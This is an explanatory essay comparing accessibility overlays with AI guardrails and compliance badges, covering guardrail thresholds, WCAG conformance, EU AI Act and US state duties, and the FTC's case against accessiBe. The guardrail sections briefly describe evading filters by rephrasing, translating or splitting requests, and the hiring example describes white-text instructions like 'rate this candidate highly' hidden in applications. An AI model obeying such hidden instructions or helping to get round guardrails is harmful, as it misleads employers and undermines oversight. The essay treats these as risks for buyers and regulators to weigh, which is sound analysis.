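# Compliance theater in AI safety products, judged by the record of accessibility overlays

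## How overlays, guardrails and badges work, and what compliance theater is

Compliance theater means producing the visible signs of meeting a rule without the conduct or result the rule requires. An exit sign above a locked door is an example. Compliance theater matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a company that deploys an AI system, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, can now buy products that vendors say make the system safe or compliant. These products include guardrails and badges. Guardrails are software that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks, changes or flags some of them. Badges are marks or certificates that a company displays to show that someone has assessed it or its product.

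Guardrails and AI badges are fairly new, and few people outside the companies that sell them have tracked their performance over several years. Accessibility overlays, which are third-party code that alters a web page in the visitor's browser, have a longer history. Vendors sell them as a way to make a site usable by disabled people. Researchers have tested overlays, disabled people have described using them, and courts and a US regulator have dealt with the consequences. That record is a useful guide to AI safety products, though how far it applies depends on how each product works.

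### What an overlay does to a page

Many disabled people use the web through assistive technology such as screen readers, which speak a page aloud or send it to a braille display. A screen reader works from the page's code, so if the developer didn't label a button, it can announce little more than "button".

A site's owner installs an overlay by adding one line of JavaScript. Jensen (2026) describes how it works in *Accessibility Overlays*. The server sends the page's source code, including its faults, and the browser uses it to build a live version of the page, called the Document Object Model (DOM). The overlay's script then runs in the browser and edits the DOM, for example by adding a label to a form field that has none. The visitor's screen reader works with the edited version. The edits disappear when the visit ends, and because the source code on the server hasn't changed, the script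 has to make them again on the next load. If the vendor's server is slow, the site's owner can do little about it.

Many overlays also add a toolbar to the page, with settings for contrast, text size and animation. Elavsky (2023), in *Option-Driven Design*, objects that this moves the work to the visitor. The toolbars do not pick up settings the visitor has already made in the browser or operating system, and they do not carry settings from one site to the next, so the visitor has to choose them again on each site.

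Editing a live page is common practice on the web, and analytics and personalization tools do it too. Jensen concludes that the problem with overlays was the promise that automation alone could make a site accessible, with nobody checking the result. Jensen's employer, AudioEye, sells a rival service that combines automated fixes with human testing, so the conclusion suits its business, but it is still a fair description of the mechanism. The University of Washington is harsher, calling overlays a "Band-aid" at best and, at worst, an extra layer that interferes with how people use a site.

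### Why software may not be able to supply what is missing

Web authors can attach a short text alternative, or alt text, to an image, which a screen reader speaks in place of the picture. The *Images Tutorial* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the main web standards, leaves the wording to the author because it depends on what the image is for. For a photograph of a kingfisher, a site about parks may need only a brief mention of a bird, while a site about birds may need its exact type and appearance. If the photograph serves as the link to a ticket page, the text should describe the link. If it is purely decorative, the text should be empty so that the screen reader skips it.

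Recognizing a kingfisher is therefore the easier part. Current AI models can also read the surrounding text and will often guess the image's purpose correctly. But some pages contain no clue to that purpose, so only the author knows it. A plausible but wrong description is harder to notice than a missing one.

Tables raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a museum lists its closing times in a grid, with days down the side and seasons across the top. A sighted visitor can look from "17:00" up to "Winter" and across to "Saturday". W3C's *Tables Tutorial* tells authors to mark header cells and data cells differently in the code, so that assistive technology can give each figure its context. Without that markup, a blind visitor hears a string of times. A script can treat the top row as headers, which is usually correct in a plain grid. But some developers use tables only to arrange content on the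 screen, and header markup in such a table would cause assistive technology to announce relationships that do not exist.

In a report from W3C (2025), a community group that included vendors' staff graded a long list of such repairs by how far software can automate them. Alt text and structural markup got the top grade, "in many cases", which the group defines as automation that can fix and verify results across a broad set of websites. But the group warns that alt text added without the author may miss an image's function, and it wants a human to tell layout tables from data tables. The lowest grade, "in no significant way", went to repairs such as rebuilding an inaccessible menu or slider and correcting the behavior of custom-built controls. The group judged rules written by people and largely left machine learning aside, so newer AI may change some of the grades. Accessibility staff at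 the University of Michigan plan to keep testing as vendors build on AI, according to the university's *Use of Overlays*.

### Why one failed criterion is enough

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) define accessibility through testable statements called success criteria, grouped into three levels. Level A is the minimum. It requires, for example, text alternatives for images and other non-text content, and a way to pause or stop audio that plays automatically for more than three seconds. Level AA adds criteria such as a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Level AAA is the strictest. A site that claims AA must also meet every Level A criterion, for a total of 55 in version 2.2 (31 at Level A and 24 at AA).

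W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Implementation Report* requires a site to satisfy every criterion at a given level, though a criterion counts as satisfied if nothing on the site falls under it, as with captions on a site without video. The UK's Department for Education, in guidance on its own services, adds that conformance always covers full pages, so an owner cannot exclude part of one.

If a checkout page meets 54 of the 55 criteria but shows its "card declined" message in gray too pale for the contrast criterion, the page does not conform to AA. This strictness has a practical reason, since a customer with low vision who cannot read the message may be unable to finish the purchase, even if the page's headings are good. A product that "fixes 90 percent of issues" may therefore leave every page on a site non-conforming. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021), a draft of the current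 version, cautions that even content that conforms to AAA will not be accessible to everyone, particularly people with cognitive, language or learning disabilities.

### What a guardrail does to a conversation

A guardrail also works from the outside and leaves the underlying model unchanged. When a customer sends a message to the bank's chatbot, an input guardrail checks it before the model receives it. Some checks may be fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a pattern that matches card numbers. Others use a classifier, a model trained on examples labeled harmful or acceptable. The classifier gives the message a score, say between 0 and 1, and the vendor or the buyer sets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a message that scores 0.85 is blocked and the customer gets a stock refusal, while one that scores 0.75 reaches the model. An output guardrail can check the model's answer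 in the same way, then block it, delete a card number from it, or let it through with a flag for staff.

An input guardrail checks only the prompt, so it cannot catch a harmful answer to an innocent question. An output guardrail checks the model's answer, which is too late to keep confidential data away from the model.

A lower threshold means fewer missed harmful items but more false alarms. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that a guardrail screens 100 harmful messages and 10,000 acceptable ones. At a threshold of 0.8, it might stop 60 of the harmful messages and 50 of the acceptable ones, for a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. At 0.5, the same classifier might stop 90 harmful messages and 800 acceptable ones,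 for rates of 90 percent and 8 percent. If a vendor advertises only the 90 percent detection rate, the buyer can't tell how many acceptable messages the guardrail would also block.

Guardrails are only partly comparable to overlays. A guardrail sorts messages, which is often easier than an overlay's task of supplying meaning that a page's author left out. A filter may almost fully enforce a narrow rule, such as keeping card numbers out of replies. But a guardrail must also withstand users who try to defeat it, which an overlay does not. Some chatbot users will rephrase a forbidden request, translate it or spread it over several messages until it scores below the threshold.

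### What a badge certifies

Badges tend to look alike on a company's website, although the assessments behind them can have little in common.

Some certificates cover an organization's procedures. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certifier reads records and interviews staff to check whether the company assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses risks and corrects mistakes, and can do this without testing the chatbot itself.

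An auditor's report on controls covers specific safeguards, such as allowing only authorized staff to change a guardrail's threshold. US software companies usually use the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on controls that the company itself has described. One type of SOC 2 report covers only the controls' design on a given date, while the other also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Most of these controls concern security and data handling, so a clean report may have no bearing on whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

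A product's test result is the number of failures counted when someone ran a particular version against particular pages or prompts. It comes closest to measuring the outcome that a safety or accessibility rule is meant to produce. It also goes out of date fastest, because a new model or a redesigned checkout page can invalidate it.

A single vendor may offer several kinds of assurance. EqualWeb, which sells an overlay, candidly states that its widget alone does not make a site fully conformant. It also sells a service in which experts audit, repair and monitor a site and issue a signed compliance certificate, so the company is certifying its own repairs. Its monitoring product gives a live score from 0 to 100, which may well help a team track repairs, but WCAG has no percentage scale for conformance.

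### Theater, fraud and honest partial help

The same software can be honest help or part of compliance theater, depending on what people claim it does and what work they then leave undone. For example, a script can add a missing language declaration so that a screen reader pronounces a French page as French. If the vendor sells it as exactly that, it is partial help and worth having. It becomes part of compliance theater when the site's owner displays an "accessible" badge because of the script and nobody looks at the checkout page again.

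Compliance theater requires only that the signs of compliance exist without the required conduct or result. Fraud also requires a person to make a false statement, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, so that someone else will rely on it. A site owner who sincerely believes the overlay vendor's claims does not commit fraud, but the site's blind customers are no better off for that. US consumer-protection law covers some cases between theater and fraud, because regulators can act against a misleading claim without proving intent. The Federal Trade Commission's order against the overlay vendor accessiBe concerned advertising claims.

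### Why buyers cannot tell

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge on drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, of which car repair is the standard example. The seller of a credence good knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, and the buyer may be unable to judge the purchase even afterwards.

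*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a garage can cheat a customer. It can do too little to cure the fault (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or do a cheap repair and bill for an expensive one (overcharging). A dishonest garage's choice depends on what the customer can check. If the customer pays only when the car runs, undertreatment is unprofitable, but overcharging is still profitable. If the customer also asks to see the old part, overcharging becomes difficult, but the garage can still profit by replacing parts that were fine.

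In their model, the market keeps sellers honest if customers are alike, if it is costly to get the diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another, and if customers can either verify the work or rely on a liability rule that protects them from an inadequate repair. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, find that no equilibrium is free of fraud, even with competition, when customers differ in patience and in the cost of searching and cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it. The market for overlays and guardrails probably resembles the second model more, because the buyers range from corner shops to banks and most cannot check the work.

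Undertreatment is the problem that buyers of overlays and guardrails are least likely to notice, although a motorist would notice it first, because the car still would not start. A site owner who sees well and uses a mouse finds the checkout page much the same whether the overlay's repair worked, failed or never ran. A customer who meets the barrier may simply leave. A guardrail's buyer can count the messages it blocked, and a long log of them looks like protection, but the log does not show which of the messages that passed were harmful.

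### Why organizations do not look

Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, since a bank could easily pay a few screen-reader users to try its website. *Institutionalized Organizations*, a sociology paper by Meyer and Rowan (1977), offers a reason why many organizations don't run such tests. Organizations set up departments, policies and programs partly because society expects them to, and they gain legitimacy and resources by doing so whether or not the work improves. One of the paper's examples is No Smoking signs, which an organization needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them.

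The expected structures often don't suit the daily work. Organizations then separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The formal structure stays visible to outsiders, staff get the job done in other ways, and managers keep inspection light because a close look would expose the gap. Activities count instead of results: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, partly because that is more stable than inspecting.

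Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that such ceremony creates "in no way fraudulent". They take no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall, since people who believe in a structure may work harder to make it function. Their article is theoretical, with examples mainly from schools, hospitals and businesses, and it ends with hypotheses for others to test. Their most useful remark for safety products may be that a product's ease of evaluation can change, because organizations and the people around them can make an output easier or harder to inspect.

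Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied similar ideas to legal rules. The Talking About Organizations podcast episode *Organizations and Law* summarizes her 1992 article on the US Civil Rights Act. The Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, which left employers to decide what compliance meant. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, traces how managers' versions of compliance spread among organizations and shaped court decisions, so civil rights law could do little to reduce inequality at work. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec draws from the book three factors that contribute to this symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries.

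Overlays sold well even though web accessibility had a clear outcome measure, WCAG. A good standard evidently does not help much if nobody applies it. AI safety is in a weaker position, because no standard of comparable authority defines when a chatbot is safe, and vendors of guardrails and certificates are among those telling buyers what compliance involves.

### The order of the checks

A buyer, auditor or regulator can best start with the duties, because "compliant" means nothing until someone names the rule, the result it requires and the party responsible, which is usually still the buyer after the purchase. Next come the vendor's claims and the evidence for them, followed by tests on the buyer's own pages or with the buyer's own prompts, which let the buyer check the product's work directly. Certificates come after the tests because they are easier to interpret once the tests have shown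 what problems there were. A certificate is only as reliable as its certifier, so this step also covers the certifier's conduct, including the allegations against Delve, a company that sells compliance software. The last step is liability, which determines who bears the loss if the product fails. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, liability can also protect a customer who cannot verify the work.

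## Which legal duties a product or certificate can meet

Vendors of compliance products usually start with features and then name the laws those features "support". A list made this way tends to omit duties that no feature addresses, and nobody notices. Buyers should first make their own list, giving for each duty the rule, what it requires, who is responsible and the date from which it applies.

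A legal duty can require a procedure or a result. Software can largely fulfill some procedural duties, such as keeping logs for six months. A duty not to discriminate against job applicants concerns results, so a company can breach it even if it follows every procedure in its handbook.

Hiring is a good test case because lawmakers in both Europe and the United States have written rules for it. A hypothetical parcel company with depots in Ireland and Colorado wants an AI system to score job applications. It subscribes to a guardrail product and holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Its legal duties would start with the EU's AI Act.

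### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count, including employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. Having a recruiter make the final decision does not exempt a system, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft guidelines, linked AI systems are also assessed as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so splitting a screening tool into a "summarizer" and a "scorer" would probably not avoid the label.

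Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's wording with this year's changes marked.

The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them, and testing the system against measures chosen in advance. Data governance requires the provider to use relevant, representative data and examine it for bias. A tool trained on ten years of a depot's hiring, when nearly all the drivers were men, would raise a bias problem. The provider must also write technical documentation that lets an authority assess the system.

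Other duties concern how the system itself works. It must log events automatically, and its design must let people understand and override its output and stop the system. It must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figure for this, such as how many qualified drivers a screening tool may wrongly reject.

Before the system goes into use, the provider checks it against these requirements in a conformity assessment. ISMS.online's *The EU AI Act August 2026 Deadline Has Been Delayed* lists two further steps, registration in an EU database and a visible CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. The provider of a hiring tool does this assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. A CE marking on hiring software is therefore the provider's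 own declaration, and buyers should not treat it as independent certification.

### The separate duties of organizations that use the system

An organization that uses a high-risk system is a deployer and has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and suspend it if a serious risk appears. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that deployers must keep the logs they control and, where they control the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative.

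Some duties are owed to the people affected. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and must tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them. According to TechRound, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that has legal effects for them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also links the Act to data protection law, under which many deployers must already write an impact assessment. The duty to write a further assessment of effects on fundamental rights applies mainly to public bodies, organizations that deliver public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer usually does not have to write one.

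A deployer can become a provider without intending to. If the parcel company instructs a general-purpose chatbot to score applications, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which spells out that the chatbot's original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A company in this position should therefore read the chatbot's terms of use before it buys anything else.

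Under the Act, guardrail vendors are mainly suppliers. A company that supplies a component of a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment lets authorities fine companies that ignore this duty, though suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The agreement is useful to a buyer because a vendor that will not describe how its guardrail fails can hardly be giving the help the Act calls for.

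### The dates after the 2026 changes

The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have started in August 2026. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, blame late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. These are the dates most likely to matter to a company that buys or uses AI products:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first banned practices, and a duty to train staff in using AI, which the EU softened in July 2026 |
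| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including the duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
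| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, stresses that the duty concerning chatbots was not part of the delay.

A hiring tool on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. Replacing the tool's underlying model would probably end the exemption, but a minor fix, such as correcting a typing error in a menu, would not. An employer should therefore ask the vendor when the product first went on sale and what has changed since. Data protection and equality law still apply during the exemption.

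### Which standards create a presumption of conformity

EU product law makes it easier for companies to show that a product meets legal requirements if they follow a "harmonised" standard. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a technical standard and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the product has to disprove conformity. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that its product meets the requirements.

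The presumption extends only as far as the standard does. A provider that follows a standard on cybersecurity gains nothing on biased training data.

The two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI in 2021. Its first harmonised standard is EN 18286:2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the bodies adopted it on 12 July and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after a Commission decision put it in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The standard covers the provider's quality management system, meaning the written policies and procedures it uses to keep its AI systems within the law. The subjects that matter most to a rejected applicant, such as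 data quality and accuracy, need separate standards, each with its own reference in the Journal.

Article 40(1) of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but quality management is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers evidently think it covers quality management too. Even so, a provider's lawyer would want to read the October decision closely before relying on it.

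ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European bodies adopted it as a European standard in March 2026, and its full name is now EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but the "EN" shows only that they adopted it. The shop page for the Irish edition, Standards.ie's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), warns customers that only standards cited in the Official Journal give a presumption. ISMS.online, which sells software for obtaining such certificates, says in *ISO 42001 harmonised standards EU AI Act presumption of conformity* that without the citation, the badge adds credibility but gives no legal protection.

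The two standards overlap, so a company with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system has a head start on EN 18286. BSI, the British standards body, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for governing AI across an organization, and EN 18286 as a response to the Act's requirements for companies that put high-risk systems on the market. A company can set many of its own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001, but lawmakers have set the objectives under the Act.

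The people who write a harmonised standard have much influence over what counts as compliance. The committee's experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and outsiders have found the process hard to follow. In November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that the bodies drafting these standards work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Edelman's account of US civil rights law is a reason to take the request seriously.

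### The one place where EU law mentions guardrails

The European Union bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 come closest to giving guardrails a legal role. They cover AI systems built to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also cover general image generators that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material, if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A recital in the amending regulation lists examples of safeguards, including refusal training, content filters and "runtime prompt guardrails".

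A vendor could truthfully advertise that EU law names its type of product. But under the same recital, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and the provider must correct reported misuse. An image generator whose guardrail fails whenever a user writes in Portuguese would have trouble meeting that test, whatever the guardrail cost. The test is a good model for other rules because it credits a product only in proportion to how well it works.

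### US laws that give credit for a framework

Some US lawmakers have tried to reward companies that follow a recognized framework. For AI, the usual candidates are ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework, a free, voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It gave a defense to a company that had found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed a framework named in the act, such as ISO/IEC 42001. The defense would have been valuable to holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, about two months before the start date. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

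Colorado's replacement law is much narrower. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the required impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The old law's defense is gone too. Companies will instead owe people disclosure that an automated tool is in use, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a way to correct errors, and meaningful human review (Mondaq, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*). Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) quotes the definition of an adverse outcome, which includes a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity, so a rejected job application would normally count.

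Skadden says the Colorado law takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to start identifying which of their tools the law covers. The law's main leniency is now the opportunity to fix problems. BillTrack50, summarizing the bill shortly before it passed, describes a 60-day notice and a chance to do so before the state acts.

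Texas still gives companies credit for following a recognized framework. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including user feedback, testing (such as attempts to break the system) and internal review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's framework or another recognized one. The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice before suing, and a company that fixes the violation in that time and documents the repair avoids the suit.

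The Texas defense therefore does not protect a company that holds a certificate but never looks for violations, and a company that tests its system can qualify without following any framework. The defense also matters less in hiring, because the Texas act requires proof of intent. A screening tool that disadvantages women by accident does not breach the act, although the employer may still be liable under federal employment law.

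Neither state's arrangement is secure. Skadden notes that the federal government has ordered a task force to identify and challenge state AI laws.

### Whether credit for a framework encourages paperwork or real work

Edelman's research supports critics of giving companies legal credit for compliance programs. If a court or regulator accepts a program as evidence of good conduct, managers have a reason to build the program that looks best in its documentation. Frameworks are especially vulnerable to this because they mostly describe processes. NIST's framework has no pass mark, so "substantial compliance" may depend on whose consultant writes the more persuasive report. A company that already has a legal defense also has less reason to pay for a test that might reveal problems.

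The argument for giving companies legal credit is that they may avoid testing without it. A test that finds discrimination creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer can later demand, so a cautious legal department may advise against testing at all. This is close to the light inspection that Meyer and Rowan described. A legal defense for companies that find their own violations makes testing less risky. Frameworks also give a small company with no AI specialist somewhere to start.

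Both arguments seem right, but about different laws, depending on what a company must do to earn credit. If a law rewards having a program, companies will set one up. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law is close to this kind, since it gives a business a defense to some data-breach claims if it maintains and follows a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. Colorado's abandoned defense also required the company to find and fix the violation. The Texas clause rewards finding the violation but does not itself require fixing it, and the company comes under pressure to do so only when the attorney general writes to it. Colorado's version was the best of these on paper, but there is not yet enough experience to confirm that, because Colorado's defense never operated and the Texas one is less than a year old.

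The EU's presumption has a similar weakness. Its first AI standard covers management procedures, which are easier to imitate on paper than a measured error rate. But the presumption can be challenged, so an authority with evidence that a hiring tool discriminates can still act against a provider with flawless procedures.

Colorado's new duties avoid some of this trouble because they are easy to check. An applicant knows whether an explanation arrived. But a company could send every explanation on time and still use a tool that rejects good candidates for bad reasons, a problem the old law at least tried to address.

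### Who keeps the duty when a site installs an overlay

Accessibility law has dealt with the same question for longer, and it leaves the duty with the site's owner. The US Justice Department's 2024 rule for state and local government covers web content that a public body provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so a public body that hires a vendor must still comply. In the EU, one law covers public-sector websites, and the European Accessibility Act has applied to online shops, consumer banking and some other services since June 2025. Both put the duty on the organization that offers the service.

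Accessibility law has its own presumption of conformity, which applies when a public body's site meets the relevant parts of EN 301 549, a European standard that incorporates WCAG. An overlay can help only by making the site meet that standard, and installing one does not in itself create the presumption.

In its guidance on web accessibility, the European Commission calls the vendors' main claim of full compliance without manual work unrealistic, because no automated tool covers all the WCAG criteria at Levels A and AA. In a 2023 joint statement, the European Disability Forum (an umbrella group for disability organizations) and the International Association of Accessibility Professionals said that overlays do not make a site accessible or compliant with European law, and can interfere with a visitor's own assistive technology. In the United States, the National Federation of the Blind revoked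 accessiBe's sponsorship of its 2021 convention over the company's conduct.

These are statements of position, and some members of the professionals' association earn their living from the manual work that vendors say overlays replace. But there is little dispute on the legal point, as EqualWeb's own caveat about its widget shows.

AI guardrails and certificates are like accessibility overlays in that buying one does not change the buyer's legal duties. The comparison fails for the AI system itself, because accessibility law gives an overlay vendor almost no duties toward a site's visitors, while the AI Act gives the provider of a hiring tool many. An employer that buys a finished hiring tool can leave the provider's duties to the vendor, because the employer never owed them, but it must still meet all of its own duties under Article 26.

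### The employer's list

Suppose the parcel company builds its own screening tool by instructing a general-purpose chatbot to score applications from 0 to 100, and launches it in January 2028. The company is then both provider and deployer, and the tool is too late for the exemption for older systems. The tool's guardrail removes home addresses from applications, catches instructions hidden in white text, such as "rate this candidate highly", and blocks abusive output. The company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how it manages AI, and the auditor did not test the tool.

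In the table, "partly supported" means that the guardrail, or the procedures behind the certificate, would do some of what the duty requires. The markings are for typical products, and a particular guardrail might do better or worse.

| Duty | Guardrail | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Partly supported | Partly supported |
| Check data for relevance and bias | Untouched | Partly supported |
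| Write technical documentation | Untouched | Partly supported |
| Record events and keep the logs | Partly supported | Untouched |
| Design for human oversight and assign competent people | Untouched | Partly supported |
| Reach appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Partly supported | Untouched |
| Run a quality management system | Untouched | Partly supported |
| Complete the conformity assessment, register the system and apply the CE marking | Untouched | Untouched |
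| Support staff in learning to use AI | Untouched | Met, if the training includes the recruiters |
| Monitor the tool in use and act on problems | Partly supported | Partly supported |
| Carry out a data protection impact assessment | Untouched | Partly supported |
| Inform workers' representatives and applicants | Untouched | Untouched |
| Explain decisions to applicants who ask | Untouched | Untouched |
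| Colorado: disclosure, explanation, correction and human review | Untouched | Untouched |
| Equality law: do not discriminate | Untouched | Untouched |

AI literacy is the only duty marked "met", partly because of the July amendment. The Act used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. It now requires them to take measures that support AI literacy, such as the training program a certified company should already have.

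The guardrail helps most with robustness, because applicants do hide instructions in their applications. It does nothing about discrimination because it checks messages one at a time, and "score: 41" is an unobjectionable message. If the tool gives women an average of 41 and equally qualified men an average of 58, the pattern shows only when somebody compares many scores. The guardrail's log could supply those scores, but a person has to decide to compare them.

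If the parcel company had bought a finished tool, its certificate would be even less useful. The tool's vendor would then have the legal duties on technical documentation and quality management, and the parcel company's certificate would have no bearing on them. The company would need to ask about the vendor's procedures and test results instead.

Several of the duties that neither purchase covers take little work. Someone has to write a notice to applicants, and someone has to be able to explain a rejection. A recruiter needs the authority to overrule a score and enough time to read the application. The discrimination check takes more work, but the parcel company could start with a spreadsheet of its own scores. New York City already requires employers there to commission a bias audit of some automated hiring tools.

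## Checking a vendor's claims against its evidence

A buyer that has listed its duties can ask a vendor which of those duties the product meets and how the vendor knows. The vendor usually holds the evidence, and a customer who pays a few hundred dollars a year is unlikely to see it. A regulator has more power to obtain it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, investigated the overlay vendor accessiBe and then published a complaint that compares the company's advertising with test results, including the company's own.

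Advertisers can break US law by making a false claim or by making a claim without adequate evidence for it at the time. The second ground is useful against compliance products because the FTC can ask what evidence the company had when it promised success, without having to show how often the product fails.

### What accessiBe promised

accessiBe, founded in Israel in 2018, sells an overlay called accessWidget. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes a 30-second video that promised compliance with WCAG and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) within 48 hours for $490 a year. That was the price of the standard plan, for sites with fewer than 1,000 pages, and most of the subscriptions that accessiBe sold were of this kind.

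According to a longer video, the product's toolbar for fonts, spacing, contrast and cursors would cover about 30 percent of WCAG's requirements as soon as the owner installed it. An AI process would then scan the site and handle the other 70 percent, including the adjustments for screen readers and keyboards. The software would rescan the site every 24 hours and repair whatever the owner had added.

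Buyers had more reason to doubt the percentages than the price. WCAG 2.1 has 50 criteria at Levels A and AA, so 30 percent would be 15 of them, which seems like too many for a toolbar of that kind to satisfy. In another video, accessiBe's former chief executive put the AI's share of the "implementation" at 80 percent and the toolbar's at 20. The two sets of figures may have measured different things, but a buyer had no way to know what either measured.

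Other claims were easier to check. In a March 2020 Facebook post, a vendor promised automatic compliance with WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. The promise included a standard, a version and a level, so anyone with the right skills could check a customer's page against each criterion.

### What the testers found

According to the FTC, manual testers found Level A and AA failures on sites running accessWidget in banking, medicine, real estate, restaurants and several other industries. Some failures were in the image descriptions that accessiBe had advertised as accurate. On one site, a screen reader would have announced a picture of steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". On another, the description called a chicken dish only "cooked food" and got the color of the plate wrong. One image's description was a string of digits.

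Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and a current model would probably recognize a steak, but many of the faults had little to do with images. One reservation form trapped keyboard users in a single month of its calendar. Some shops did not tell screen-reader users that an item had been added to the cart. A mortgage calculator displayed the down payment as "20%", but a screen reader would have read out the word "text". These are faults in custom-built controls, which the W3C community group had graded among the hardest to repair automatically.

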